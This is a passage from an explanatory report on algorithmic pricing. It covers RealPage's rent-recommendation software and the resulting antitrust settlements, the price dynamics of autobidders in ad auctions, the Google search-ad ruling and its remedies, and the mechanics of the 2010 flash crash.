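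"Sold-out mode" started when a floor plan reached its target occupancy, even if some apartments were still empty. The program then recommended the highest rent competitors charged. Until 2022, it had used 95 percent of the highest rent the floor plan itself had recently achieved.

The fourth rule, "revenue protection", which landlords could not turn off, did the most to change the goal a landlord had set. Suppose a landlord wants to fill eight apartments, and the program predicts that six will lease at $2,000 a month or seven at $1,700. Six tenants would bring in $12,000 a month and seven only $11,900, so the program replaces the target of eight with six. In June 2023, a landlord with many vacancies told RealPage that the model was not cutting rents much and that something in it was broken. RealPage replied that the model still projected more revenue from leasing fewer units at higher prices.

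### RealPage's defense

RealPage's main argument is that landlords make the decisions, since they may refuse any recommendation and did so about half the time. According to Courthouse News, the company also says that it often recommends lower rents, does not share competitive data, and never advises landlords to keep vacant apartments off the market. The last claim is compatible with the complaint, because under revenue protection the apartments stay listed, but at a rent that fewer people will pay. The claim about sharing data is true in a narrow sense, because landlords saw a recommendation and a market range but not their rivals' individual leases.

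RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman, quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), believes that using private rent records led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because the rents in them are typically lower than advertised rents. A program that used only advertised rents would indeed overestimate market rents. But hidden discounts also help competition, because high prices are harder to sustain when rivals are unlikely to notice a cut, as Keppo and colleagues' formula showed. Pooled records give the software data on discounts, such as a free month's rent, that no rival could see in an advertisement.

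RealPage also blames high rents on a shortage of housing. The shortage surely explains much of what tenants pay, but the software could still have raised rents further. The shortage does make before-and-after comparisons poor evidence of the software's effect. For example, the complaint cites a landlord that raised rents by more than 25 percent within eleven months of adopting YieldStar. The landlord said it had brought its competitors' rents up too, but a housing shortage would also make rents rise together.

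### What the software added to rents

The main academic estimate of the software's effect on rents comes from Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They combined data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 with hand-collected records of when management companies adopted pricing software. They then estimated how renters choose between buildings, and calculated what rents would be if each landlord maximized its own profit and what they would be if landlords using the software maximized their joint profit. The joint-profit assumption fitted actual rents better, and they estimated the resulting increase at about $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year in total.

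In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers built on the same approach in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* and reached a higher estimate. It found that the software cost renters in affected apartments an estimated average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Those figures imply about 4.5 million apartments, so nearly all of the difference from the academic estimate comes from the higher monthly amount. For Atlanta, the council estimated $181 a month.

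Neither study observed the rents that landlords would have charged without the software. Both calculated them from a model of demand, so the results would change if the model misjudged how sensitive renters are to price. Calder-Wang and Kim's test can show only which of two descriptions fits better, and both may be wrong. For example, landlords that use similar demand estimates may all make the same mistake, as the sellers studied by Baek and colleagues did, and their rents could then look coordinated. The council's calculation assumes coordination, so it estimates what coordination would cost without testing whether it took place. The academic data also end before the pandemic, and therefore predate some of the features described in the complaint.

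A direct comparison between buildings that use the software and their neighbors would have a different problem. Suppose three landlords have no costs, and the number of apartments each one lets is

1 − own rent + 0.25 × (sum of the other two rents).

If all three landlords compete, each charges 2/3, scaled here to $1,500. If two maximize their joint profit and the third maximizes its own, the two charge $1,761 and the third, facing weaker competition, charges $1,565. An economist who compared the two groups would find a difference of $196 and miss a quarter of the true increase of $261. The numbers are arbitrary, but such comparisons are likely to understate the increase wherever neighbors also raise their prices. The third landlord gains most even though it does not use the software. Its profit rises by 9 percent, while the other two landlords' profits rise by only 3 percent.

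Calder-Wang and Kim also found that users of the software cut rents faster than other landlords in downturns and filled more apartments. In booms, they raised rents faster and accepted more vacancies. This supports RealPage's claim that its recommendations go both up and down, and is what better forecasting would produce. It seems at first to contradict the complaint's allegation that the software resists price cuts.

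The researchers' finding and the prosecutors' claim can both be true because they use different comparisons. The researchers compared users with landlords that set rents in other ways, many of whom may be slow to react. Prosecutors compared the final recommendation with what the program would have recommended without its guardrails. A program can cut rents sooner than a slow landlord and still cut them by less than it would without guardrails. RealPage's marketing fits this reading. The company promises to curb both the instinct to cut prices dramatically in a weak market and the instinct to hold them while tenants leave. Prosecutors quote this passage to show that the software kept rents high, but they emphasize only the first instinct in their complaint.

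### From a news report to a court judgment

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, published an investigation in 2022 in which legal experts said RealPage's software could lead to cartel-like behavior. Tenants then filed a series of class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The suits became a single case in federal court in Nashville.

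The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in North Carolina on August 23, 2024. On January 7, 2025, they added six landlords: Camden, Cortland, Cushman & Wakefield (with its affiliate Pinnacle), Greystar, LivCor and Willow Bridge. The plaintiffs claimed that sharing the data was illegal, that the landlords had agreed with RealPage to align their prices, and that RealPage had monopolized the market for rent-pricing software. The case continued under the Trump administration.

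On November 24, 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gave the company 180 days to change its software. The table compares the main terms with the features described in the complaint.

| Feature | According to the complaint | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
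| Competitors' private records in nightly pricing | Used in nearly every step | Not allowed, except for buildings with little history of their own |
| Competitors' records in training | Included recent leases | Must be at least 12 months old and not from leases still in force |
| Automatic acceptance | On by default at 3% a day and 8% a week | Each user must set the limits |
| Market minimum | No recommendation below it | Users may allow recommendations as far below the range as above it |
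| Governor | Held back decreases more than increases | Equal limits both ways, which the user sets |
| Revenue protection | Reduced the landlord's leasing target | Not allowed |
| Sold-out mode | Used competitors' highest rent | May use only the building's own data |
| Refusals | Needed a reason and could go to a supervisor | RealPage may not discourage them |

The exception for buildings with little history lets RealPage fill gaps with another owner's data only if the building's owner has no comparable building. The data must come from a different metropolitan area, RealPage may not use the same data for two owners in the same area, and it must stop once the building has two years of records. RealPage may use old data on competitors' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. No model may identify differences between areas smaller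 than a state.

RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for private information and stop discussing pricing strategies at its user meetings. A court-appointed monitor will inspect its code for at least three years. The judgment lasts seven years, though the Justice Department may end it after four. For five years, the department may also ask the court for additional terms if the existing ones prove inadequate.

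The ban covers only private records, so the software may still use competitors' advertised rents. Brown and MacKay's work on online retailers suggests that programs that react to public prices can raise prices without any shared data. The terms on nightly pricing also exempt information about competitors that a landlord enters itself. RealPage may not share this information with other landlords or train its models on it, but may use it to price that landlord's own apartments. Landlords used to gather such information by calling one another weekly, and the settlement with RealPage does not bind landlords.

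Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that a group favoring stricter enforcement criticized the deal, and that the government told the court the deal fully resolved the problem. The judge approved the deal in May 2026. Reports differ on how final the approval was. MLex's article is titled *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), but its summary mentions only "preliminary approval".

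The headline is right on that point. There is no preliminary stage under the federal law on such settlements, because the judge decides only once, after public comment, whether the deal is in the public interest. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on May 19 that the judge had approved the deal, and WSOC-TV described a final judgment of nearly 40 pages. In a July filing about another defendant, the Department of Justice (2026) described the RealPage judgment as already entered. But the headline is wrong to include the states. The North Carolina attorney general's office told WSOC-TV that its own case was still active.

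### The landlords' settlements and the open claims

Cortland settled with the Justice Department on the day prosecutors added it to the case. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, settled in August 2025, and the judge approved its deal on March 2, 2026. LivCor settled in December 2025, and Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, settled in July 2026. PolicyRisk's *Feds Bust Rental Giants for Secret Price-Fixing Scheme* summarizes a later federal notice of a proposed deal with Pinnacle.

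Willow Bridge's terms close one of the gaps in RealPage's. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that Willow Bridge may not ask competitors for private information or use it to set rents, whether the information comes through software, a phone call or a shared document. Willow Bridge also may not attend RealPage's user meetings or agree with a competing manager to use the same program. It may not combine pricing data from buildings it manages that have different owners, since those owners compete with each other.

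Greystar and LivCor have each agreed to pay $7 million to nine states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Tennessee. Washington, the tenth state in the amended complaint, took its claims to its own state court in 2025. LivCor's deal was entered by a judge in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Its text, the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026), leaves tenants free to sue and lets the states seek damages on their residents' behalf.

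In October 2026, the federal court in Nashville approved the tenants' class settlements, worth nearly $360 million. That is about a tenth of what the White House economists estimated the software cost renters in 2023 alone. A settlement also reflects the chance that the tenants would have lost, so the gap does not show that either number is wrong.

Several government claims remain open. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement makes the states' antitrust claims pointless. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument. The judgment preserves the right of states that have not settled to sue RealPage. Kentucky has a separate federal case, in which Greystar has settled, according to Law360's *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*.

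The District of Columbia is suing RealPage and several landlords in its own court. *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case* (Brown, 2026) reports that two landlords settled in June. Two others agreed to pay $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. The remaining defendants were due to face a jury on March 29, 2027, but the judge has canceled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

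### Whether anyone chose these rents

One could describe these rents as an outcome that nobody chose. Each landlord set goals for its own buildings, such as a target occupancy, and no landlord told the software what a rival should charge. The program recalculated millions of rents every night, so no person could have picked the amount a particular tenant paid. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right that rents rose by $25 a month, probably nobody at RealPage or any landlord had that figure in mind.

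Remarks by a RealPage vice president show that at least one senior person foresaw the direction of the change, toward higher rents across the market, and presented it to customers as a benefit. The executive said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing, and that users would "likely move in unison versus against each other". The same executive saw rents at buildings that used YieldStar follow strikingly similar paths in 2020, and acknowledged in testimony that the program had contributed to rising market rents. Prosecutors selected these remarks from a large collection of documents, and selling software with a slogan about rising tides does not prove that rents rose as a result.

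Landlords seem to have differed in how much they knew. A director at Greystar testified that she understood her company and its competitors were pooling their data. Before buying the software, some landlords asked RealPage whether nearby buildings used it. A prospective client told RealPage that using other subscribers' private data was "classic price fixing". The Justice Department claims that Willow Bridge and the other users understood that the software was likely to align their prices, but Willow Bridge settled before that claim was tested at trial.

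Some of the evidence has little to do with software. At an online meeting of YieldStar users in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about fifteen minutes telling one another their plans for renewal increases and discounts. A Willow Bridge representative asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" and added a smiley face. Competitors who talk like this could push up rents without software. The conversations make it harder to blame the algorithm or to say that the higher rents surprised everyone. A later section covers the legal question of whether using the same software can itself count as an agreement, along with the state bans on such software and RealPage's challenge to New York's.

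The managers who accepted recommendations each morning probably had the least foresight. They saw a market range and a suggested rent, and refusing the suggestion might bring a call to their supervisor. A company had more power because it could turn off automatic acceptance or cancel its contract. That would have freed its rents from the floor and the governor, but its competitors would still have received recommendations based on pooled data. The example of the three landlords suggests that the company would have kept charging more than the competitive rent.

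RealPage had the most control over the direction of rents. When it changed sold-out mode in 2022, the software began recommending that full buildings match their most expensive competitors, and no landlord had to change its goals. The company could have removed the floor in the same way. In November 2025, it told customers that the settlement would formalize changes it had "already made or planned" and would not disrupt their operations. Correcting the software was evidently not difficult, but RealPage had little reason to do so before the lawsuits because it sold the software on the promise of higher revenue.

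## Automated bidding and prices in advertising auctions

Unlike the rental market in which RealPage recommended rents, online advertising has an operator. When someone searches on Google, Google auctions the advertising space on the results page, and it also offers advertisers software that bids for them. Here the software works for buyers, so if bidding programs stop competing with one another, prices fall below the competitive level and the seller earns less.

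### From a return target to a bid

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the runner-up's bid in a second-price auction. If the two highest bids are 5 and 3, the winner pays 5 in the first format and 3 in the second.

In a second-price auction, an advertiser that wants profit should bid exactly what the space is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding more would only win it space that costs more than it is worth. In a first-price auction, bidding that amount would leave no profit, so the advertiser has to guess how much less it can bid and still win.

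Most advertisers now leave these decisions to an autobidder, software that bids to meet a stated target. A typical target is as many purchases as possible at an average of no more than $2 each. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues at Google (2024) suggest why advertisers prefer such a target to profit. Advertisers can check it themselves, because they see what they spent and what they sold. They can also compare it across websites, television and print, and companies already judge their marketing departments by similar figures.

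To turn the target into bids, the autobidder counts each purchase as worth the most the advertiser will pay, here $2. A click with a 10 percent chance of leading to a purchase is then worth 20 cents. The advertiser meets its target if

U = total value won − total amount paid

is at least zero. U is the slack in the target. The autobidder tries to win as much value as it can without letting U fall below zero, so it treats any slack as money it can still spend.

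An automated bidder multiplies its value for every item by the same number *m* and bids the result. It then wins every item that costs less than *m* times its value, so it buys the items that give the most value per dollar. When each item is a tiny part of the total, no other way of bidding in second-price auctions does better.

Suppose four items are for sale. The first two are worth 8 together, and the highest rival bids for them add up to 7. The third is worth 7, but a rival bids 8 for it. The fourth is too expensive to matter. With *m* = 1, the autobidder wins the first two items and has a slack of 1. A profit-seeking advertiser would stop there. With *m* = 7/6, the autobidder also bids 8.17 for the third item and wins it for 8, so it pays 15 in total for items worth 15. Its target allows this because the slack of 1 from the first two items covers the loss of 1 on the third.

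In practice, the autobidder finds the right multiplier by trial. It raises *m* while there is slack and lowers it after overspending. Paes Leme and colleagues write this as

d*m*/d*t* = U,

so the multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack. Engineers use the same kind of rule to control room temperature. It follows that the total slack over any period equals the change in *m* over that period. If *m* is 1.3 at the start of a month and 1.3 at the end, the advertiser has met its target exactly, whatever happened in between.

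### Two autobidders, then three

Each autobidder's purchases depend on the others' bids, so each one adjusts to a market that the others are changing. Suppose advertisers A and B compete for two advertising slots in second-price auctions. A values the first slot at 2 and the second at 1, and B values the first at 1 and the second at 2. As long as neither multiplier is more than twice the other, each advertiser wins the slot it prefers and pays the other's bid for that slot, which is the other's multiplier times its value of 1.

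The market is in unstable balance when both multipliers are 2. Suppose A starts at 1.5 and B at 1.4. A pays 1.4 and has a slack of 0.6, while B pays 1.5 and has a slack of 0.5. Both raise their multipliers, but A does so faster, which raises B's price and further reduces B's slack. Once A's multiplier passes 2, B is paying more than its slot is worth and has to lower its multiplier, which makes A's slot cheaper. Eventually A wins both slots.

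| Multipliers of A and B | Value A wins | Value B wins | Paid to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (each bids its value) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 (unstable balance) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Just over 2, and 1 (where bidding settles) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If B had started slightly ahead, it would have won both slots. Neither advertiser's goal involves the other, and both meet their targets, though B does so by spending nothing. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two autobidders always converge, for any number of items, if each item is a tiny part of the total and the multipliers stay bounded.

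With three advertisers, bidding may never settle. Suppose each has a favorite slot worth 2 and also values the next advertiser's favorite at 1, so that A sets B's price, B sets C's and C sets A's. If A raises its multiplier, B pays more and lowers its own. C then pays less and raises its multiplier, which makes A's slot more expensive, so A cuts back. A's cut has the opposite effects, which eventually lead A to raise its multiplier again. In simulations from three random starting points, the multipliers always ended up in the same repeating cycle. Prices rise and fall even though no advertiser's values or targets change. Each advertiser meets its target exactly over a full cycle, so it could not detect the cycle from its average return.

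In a ring of four advertisers, an increase in A's bid would lead, through the others' responses, to a further increase by A, so the market settles with every second advertiser bidding high. With five advertisers, the bids cycle again. When Paes Leme and colleagues linked three rings of three, they found two cycles that never line up, so the pattern never repeats exactly.

These results come from simulations, but the paper also proves that cycles are possible. For any system of linear equations that describes how quantities change over time, it constructs a market of autobidders that follows the same path. In one such market, two multipliers trace a circle. Another proof turns any network of logic gates into a market whose stable states match the network's consistent settings. Some networks have no consistent setting, and their markets do not settle. Finding a consistent setting is NP-hard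 in general, which means no known method is fast in every case. Even someone who knew every advertiser's values and targets might therefore be unable to predict where prices will end up.

### Chaos, and how much of it is proved

A cycle is predictable once someone has noticed it, but in a chaotic system tiny differences grow until prediction fails, even though the rules contain no chance. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that autobidders following the same rule, d*m*/d*t* = U, can be chaotic. It proves that they can imitate a broad class of systems as closely as one likes, including Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit known for its chaotic voltages.

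A system that closely imitates a chaotic one may not be chaotic itself, because small errors in the rules of motion can sometimes change long-run behavior. The researchers therefore estimated numerically how fast nearby starting points separate in the imitation, and their estimate implies that a small difference doubles about every five units of the model's time. They also checked a geometric condition that implies chaos, though without the rigorous error bounds that an earlier researcher had used for the original circuit. For autobidders that adjust continuously, the researchers have thus proved the imitation, but their evidence of chaos, while strong, is numerical.

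Chaos itself has been proved for autobidders that adjust in separate steps, and in much simpler markets. It can arise with two autobidders and two items, or with a single autobidder facing reserve prices (minimum prices set by the seller). The proofs require steps large enough that the autobidder overshoots its target, overcorrects and overshoots again. The software's operator could prevent this by making the steps smaller.

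Smaller steps would not help in the continuous case, but that market is highly artificial. To make one multiplier move opposite to another, Anagnostides and colleagues add an advertiser and a continuous range of items, with reserve prices from 1.05 to 2 in carefully chosen quantities. They need three such additions, plus more items to reproduce the circuit's one nonlinear part. Both papers also assume that autobidders predict values perfectly and that the same items come up for sale forever, conditions no advertiser operates under. The papers therefore show that nobody can promise stability in general, but not that real advertising prices are chaotic. In a real market, it would be hard to tell chaos from ordinary changes in demand.

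### The value guarantee

Markets that never settle can still work tolerably well. Anagnostides and colleagues cite two results, by Gaitonde and coauthors in 2023 and Lucier and coauthors in 2024, about bidding rules closely related to the one above. If all advertisers use such rules, their total value is at least half of the most that any assignment of the items could achieve, whether or not the bids converge. (The measure, liquid welfare, does not count value beyond what an advertiser's budget could pay for.)

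A simple example shows how half the value can be lost. Suppose A wins a slot worth 1 and pays nothing because nobody else wants the slot. A second slot is worth 1 to B and almost nothing to A. Since A got the first slot for free, it can raise its multiplier until it outbids B, pay 1 for the second slot and still meet its target. The total value is then about 1, but it would have been 2 if B had won the second slot.

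The guarantee covers only total value, not how advertisers share it or what they pay. In the earlier two-slot market, bidding settled at a total value of 3 out of a possible 4, which is above half, but B got nothing. The platform's revenue in that market could be anywhere from 2 to 4, depending on the multipliers, even when the same advertisers won the same slots.

### Changing the auction format

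The auctioneer can stop these cycles by charging winners their own bids. An autobidder that bids *m* times each item's value then pays *m* times the value it wins. Its slack is (1 − *m*) times that value, which is negative when *m* is above 1 and positive when *m* is below 1, whatever its rivals do. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that all multipliers therefore go to 1. In the two-slot market, A and B would each win their preferred slot and pay 2 for it. Total value and the platform's revenue would both rise from 3 to 4.

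They also simulated mixtures of the two formats in a market of linked rings. Bidding settled once the winner's own bid made up more than about 15 percent of the price, so a fairly small change in the rules was enough to settle it. But multiplying all values by the same number is not always the best way to bid in a first-price auction, and an advertiser with better software might bid differently.

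Advertisers might also bid in cycles, as they did in the early years of search advertising. Around 2000, the search company Overture sold ad positions in first-price auctions. Advertisers outbid each other by a cent at a time until one gave up the top position and dropped its bid. Its rival then lowered its own bid to just above that one, and the climb began again. The price cycles of Amazon's resetting programs run the other way, with prices falling gradually and then jumping. Overture's advertisers could lower a single bid to the least that would win, which an autobidder that uses one multiplier for all its bids cannot do.

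### Learning bidders that pay too little

Bidding programs that pursue profit can also learn to keep their bids low. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners described earlier, bid for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs could choose bids in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95, which is what two competitive bidders should end up bidding in both first-price and second-price auctions. They kept no record of past bids, so they could not plan to punish each other. The researchers ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. In second-price auctions, the programs learned to bid competitively. In first-price auctions, the average bid was 0.24, about a quarter of the competitive level.

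Suppose both programs bid 0.20. They win equally often, so each earns an average of 0.40 per auction. In a second-price auction, a program that raises its bid by any amount wins every time, pays 0.20 and earns 0.80. It gains nothing by lowering its bid again, because its own bid does not affect what it pays. In a first-price auction, bidding 0.25 earns 0.75, but bidding 0.80 earns only 0.20, so the winner learns to stay just one step above its rival. When the loser tries other bids, the two programs are likely to end up at the same low bid again.

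Low bids also persist because, as in the pricing experiments, each program updates only its estimate for the bid it just made. Suppose both programs have moved from 0.30 to 0.40. Their estimates for 0.30 are still higher, based on what it earned earlier, so they soon drift back to it. If the auctioneer reveals the lowest bid that would have won, a program can work out what every other bid would have earned. Against a rival bidding 0.40, a bid of 0.30 earns nothing, so the program's estimate for 0.30 falls sharply. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that with this information, bids rose to highly competitive levels even in first-price auctions.

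The language models in the previous experiments competed less when they had information about rivals, because they used it to follow a high price. The Q-learning bidders instead used such information to correct a mistaken estimate.

When Google moved display advertising (the banners and images on other companies' websites) to first-price auctions in its Ad Manager product in 2019, it began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. That choice is consistent with the simulation, but it does not show that Google's bidders had been colluding or would have started to.

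Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, doubt that collusion between bidding programs explains why some ad exchanges reported losing revenue after switching to first-price auctions. They reproduced the low bids found earlier with Q-learning programs, but the effect was not robust to changes in the programs' settings, and they saw no collusion when Q-learners faced other common learning programs. They suggest another explanation, which is that bidding firms often maximize the ratio of profit to cost rather than profit itself. With such bidders, second-price auctions bring in more revenue than first-price auctions even if everyone bids competitively, although the difference shrinks as more bidders take part.

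The first-price format raised revenue in the two-slot market with return targets and a single multiplier, but it lowers revenue with profit-to-cost ratios. An auctioneer therefore needs to know what goals advertisers have given their software to predict how a change of format will affect its revenue. The three researchers explain that exchanges struggle to measure this effect even after a switch, because prices also vary with the season, the type of website and the wider economy.

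Advertisers can also lower prices on purpose by sharing a bidding agent. Suppose a media agency bids for two clients who value an ad slot at 10 and 8, and the best outside bid is 5. If both clients bid their values, the first wins and pays 8. If the agency holds back the lower bid, the first client pays 5. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, prove that for a common class of autobidders this arrangement gives the group at least as much total value in the long run as separate bidding does. It also helps every member stay within its target, as long as the members' two highest values are high enough relative to outside bids. The agency has the same position among buyers that a pricing vendor has among sellers, but here the seller of the ad space loses revenue from the coordination.

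### How Google raised the price of search ads

In the simulations, the auctioneer changes a rule and observes the effect. A court has found that Google did this in its search business to raise prices. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in 2020, and in August 2024 a judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) repeats the findings on advertising and sets out what Google must do about them.

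In a 2024 ruling quoted in the US Department of Justice's trial slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a court found that Google had profitably raised prices "substantially above the competitive level". The judge based this finding on evidence about Google's conduct, not on a price calculated from a demand formula. According to the ruling, Google's adjustments to its auctions raised the price of text ads for years without advertisers noticing. Google "took care to avoid blowback from advertisers" and deliberately raised prices in small increments, so that each increase would pass for the ordinary "noise" of an auction. The court concluded that Google could make these "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks" without fear of losing advertisers.

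Google also changed which auctions advertisers entered. Until 2014, an advertiser could choose to bid only on searches that matched its keyword exactly or almost exactly. Google then withdrew that option, so more advertisers entered each auction and prices rose.

Return targets can make such increases harder to see. In the four-item example, the autobidder paid 7 for its first two items and used the slack of 1 to win a third. Suppose the platform raises its reserve prices so that the first two items cost 8. The autobidder then has no slack and has to give up the third item. Its advertiser used to pay 15 for a value of 15 and now pays 8 for a value of 8, so its report still shows the target exactly met. The rival that wins the third item pays the autobidder's losing bid, which is between 7 and 8. The platform therefore collects between 15 and 16 for the three items, up from 15. An advertiser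 could notice that it was buying less, but it could just as easily blame weaker demand or a stronger rival.

### The remedies and where they stand

The court ordered Google to disclose important changes to its text ad auctions. Google objected that reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year, so the order will cover only certain types, such as changes that Google expects will raise the typical advertiser's price by more than a set percentage. A technical committee will help the Justice Department and the states define those types.

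The US District Court for the District of Columbia refused two other requests that would have given advertisers more information or choice. It saw little evidence that giving advertisers detailed data on each ad placement would increase competition, so it did not order Google to do so. It also declined to make Google bring back exact keyword matching, partly because of autobidding. A Google vice president testified that automated bids had largely removed the need for the option. The plaintiffs' marketing expert replied that keywords determine which searches an ad competes for, while autobidding determines only how much to bid. The expert's reasoning was sound, since an advertiser may want to stay out of an auction whatever the price. But the plaintiffs called no advertiser to testify that it still needed the option, and the court would not order a product change without persuasive evidence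 that it would benefit competition.

The disclosure rule has been slow to start. The judgment's limits on Google's contracts took effect on February 3, 2026. In May, the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) stated that the first three committee members had been at work for five weeks and that two seats were empty. The plaintiffs had not yet proposed which auction changes Google must report, and nobody had signed the agreement that would let the committee examine Google's code. At the end of July, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), the two sides were still negotiating whether courts could compel the committee's staff to testify. The judgment lasts six years, and the judge expected the committee to need the first year to get organized.

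Google and the government have both appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported in February that the Justice Department and the states were challenging the remedies. They object in particular to Google's freedom to keep sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google wants the monopoly finding overturned and argues that it competed on the merits. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also told the trial judge that enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching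 With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Whether the platform has direction

An advertiser can adjust its own spending by tightening or loosening its target, but it has little influence over the market's prices. In an unstable market, it cannot be sure whether prices will rise or fall when it changes its target. It also cannot easily move its spending elsewhere. The court found that advertisers divide their budgets among search engines largely in line with each engine's market share.

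In search advertising, Google clearly has more control over prices than its advertisers do. It could raise prices in general by changing the auction, although it did not choose the price of any particular ad, which still depended on thousands of autobidders. Google could try a change and keep it if it worked, so it did not need to calculate in advance how the bidders would respond. A Google executive testified that only a fraction of the company's advertising experiments become permanent.

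This power depended on advertisers having no alternative. In display advertising, several exchanges compete, and some lost money after changing their auction format, so running an auction does not guarantee control over the result. Google's position there is still strong enough that it lost a second antitrust case, in Virginia. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reports that on September 2, 2026, the judge in that case refused to make Google sell its ad exchange.

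The judge instead changed the rules of Google's ad exchange. According to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*, Google must share real-time bid data with competing ad servers, the programs that choose which ad a website shows. Websites will be able to set a different minimum price for each bidder. The order also bans "first look" and "last look", which let a favored buyer bid before its competitors or after seeing their offers. A judge can thus change the direction of an advertising market without setting any price. But she rejected a proposal to publish the code that chooses the winning bid, so advertisers and websites still cannot check for themselves how Google makes that choice.

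## Trading programs that react to one another

Bidding programs may push advertising prices up and down for months, perhaps even chaotically, without alarming anyone, but trading programs can make prices swing within minutes. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, although no news could explain either move.

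### A selling rule that fed on its own volume

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the flash crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their joint report. According to the summary, investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. The E-mini, the most heavily traded stock index future, is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 per contract that day. Standing offers to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

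At 2:32, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its stock holdings against a further fall. The report doesn't name the seller, but others later identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its program was set only to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The firm had made a sale of this size within the previous year, but it had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

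Setting a program to sell a small share of market volume may not keep it from overwhelming the market, because the same contract can add to volume many times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. Suppose everyone else trades 20,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9 percent of that, or 1,800. If fast traders buy those contracts and pass them around so that each changes hands five times within the minute, volume rises by 9,000, to 29,000. The program sells 2,610 the next minute, which raises volume again, and its sales eventually level off at about 3,270 a minute.

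| Times each contract changes hands | Contracts the program ends up selling per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 (the buyer keeps it) | 1,980 |
| 5 | 3,270 |
| 9 | 9,470 |
| 12 | No limit, because sales keep growing |

The last row follows from the same arithmetic as the fly book's price. Each contract sold leads to 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 sales in the next minute. Because this number is above 1, sales grow each minute until the order runs out or something else stops them.

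High-frequency traders did most of the reselling. These firms use programs to buy and sell within seconds, and they try to hold very little. They first bought about 3,300 contracts more than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, although long-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

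The price fell by about 3 percent in the four minutes after 2:41, then by another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

### How five seconds stopped the fall

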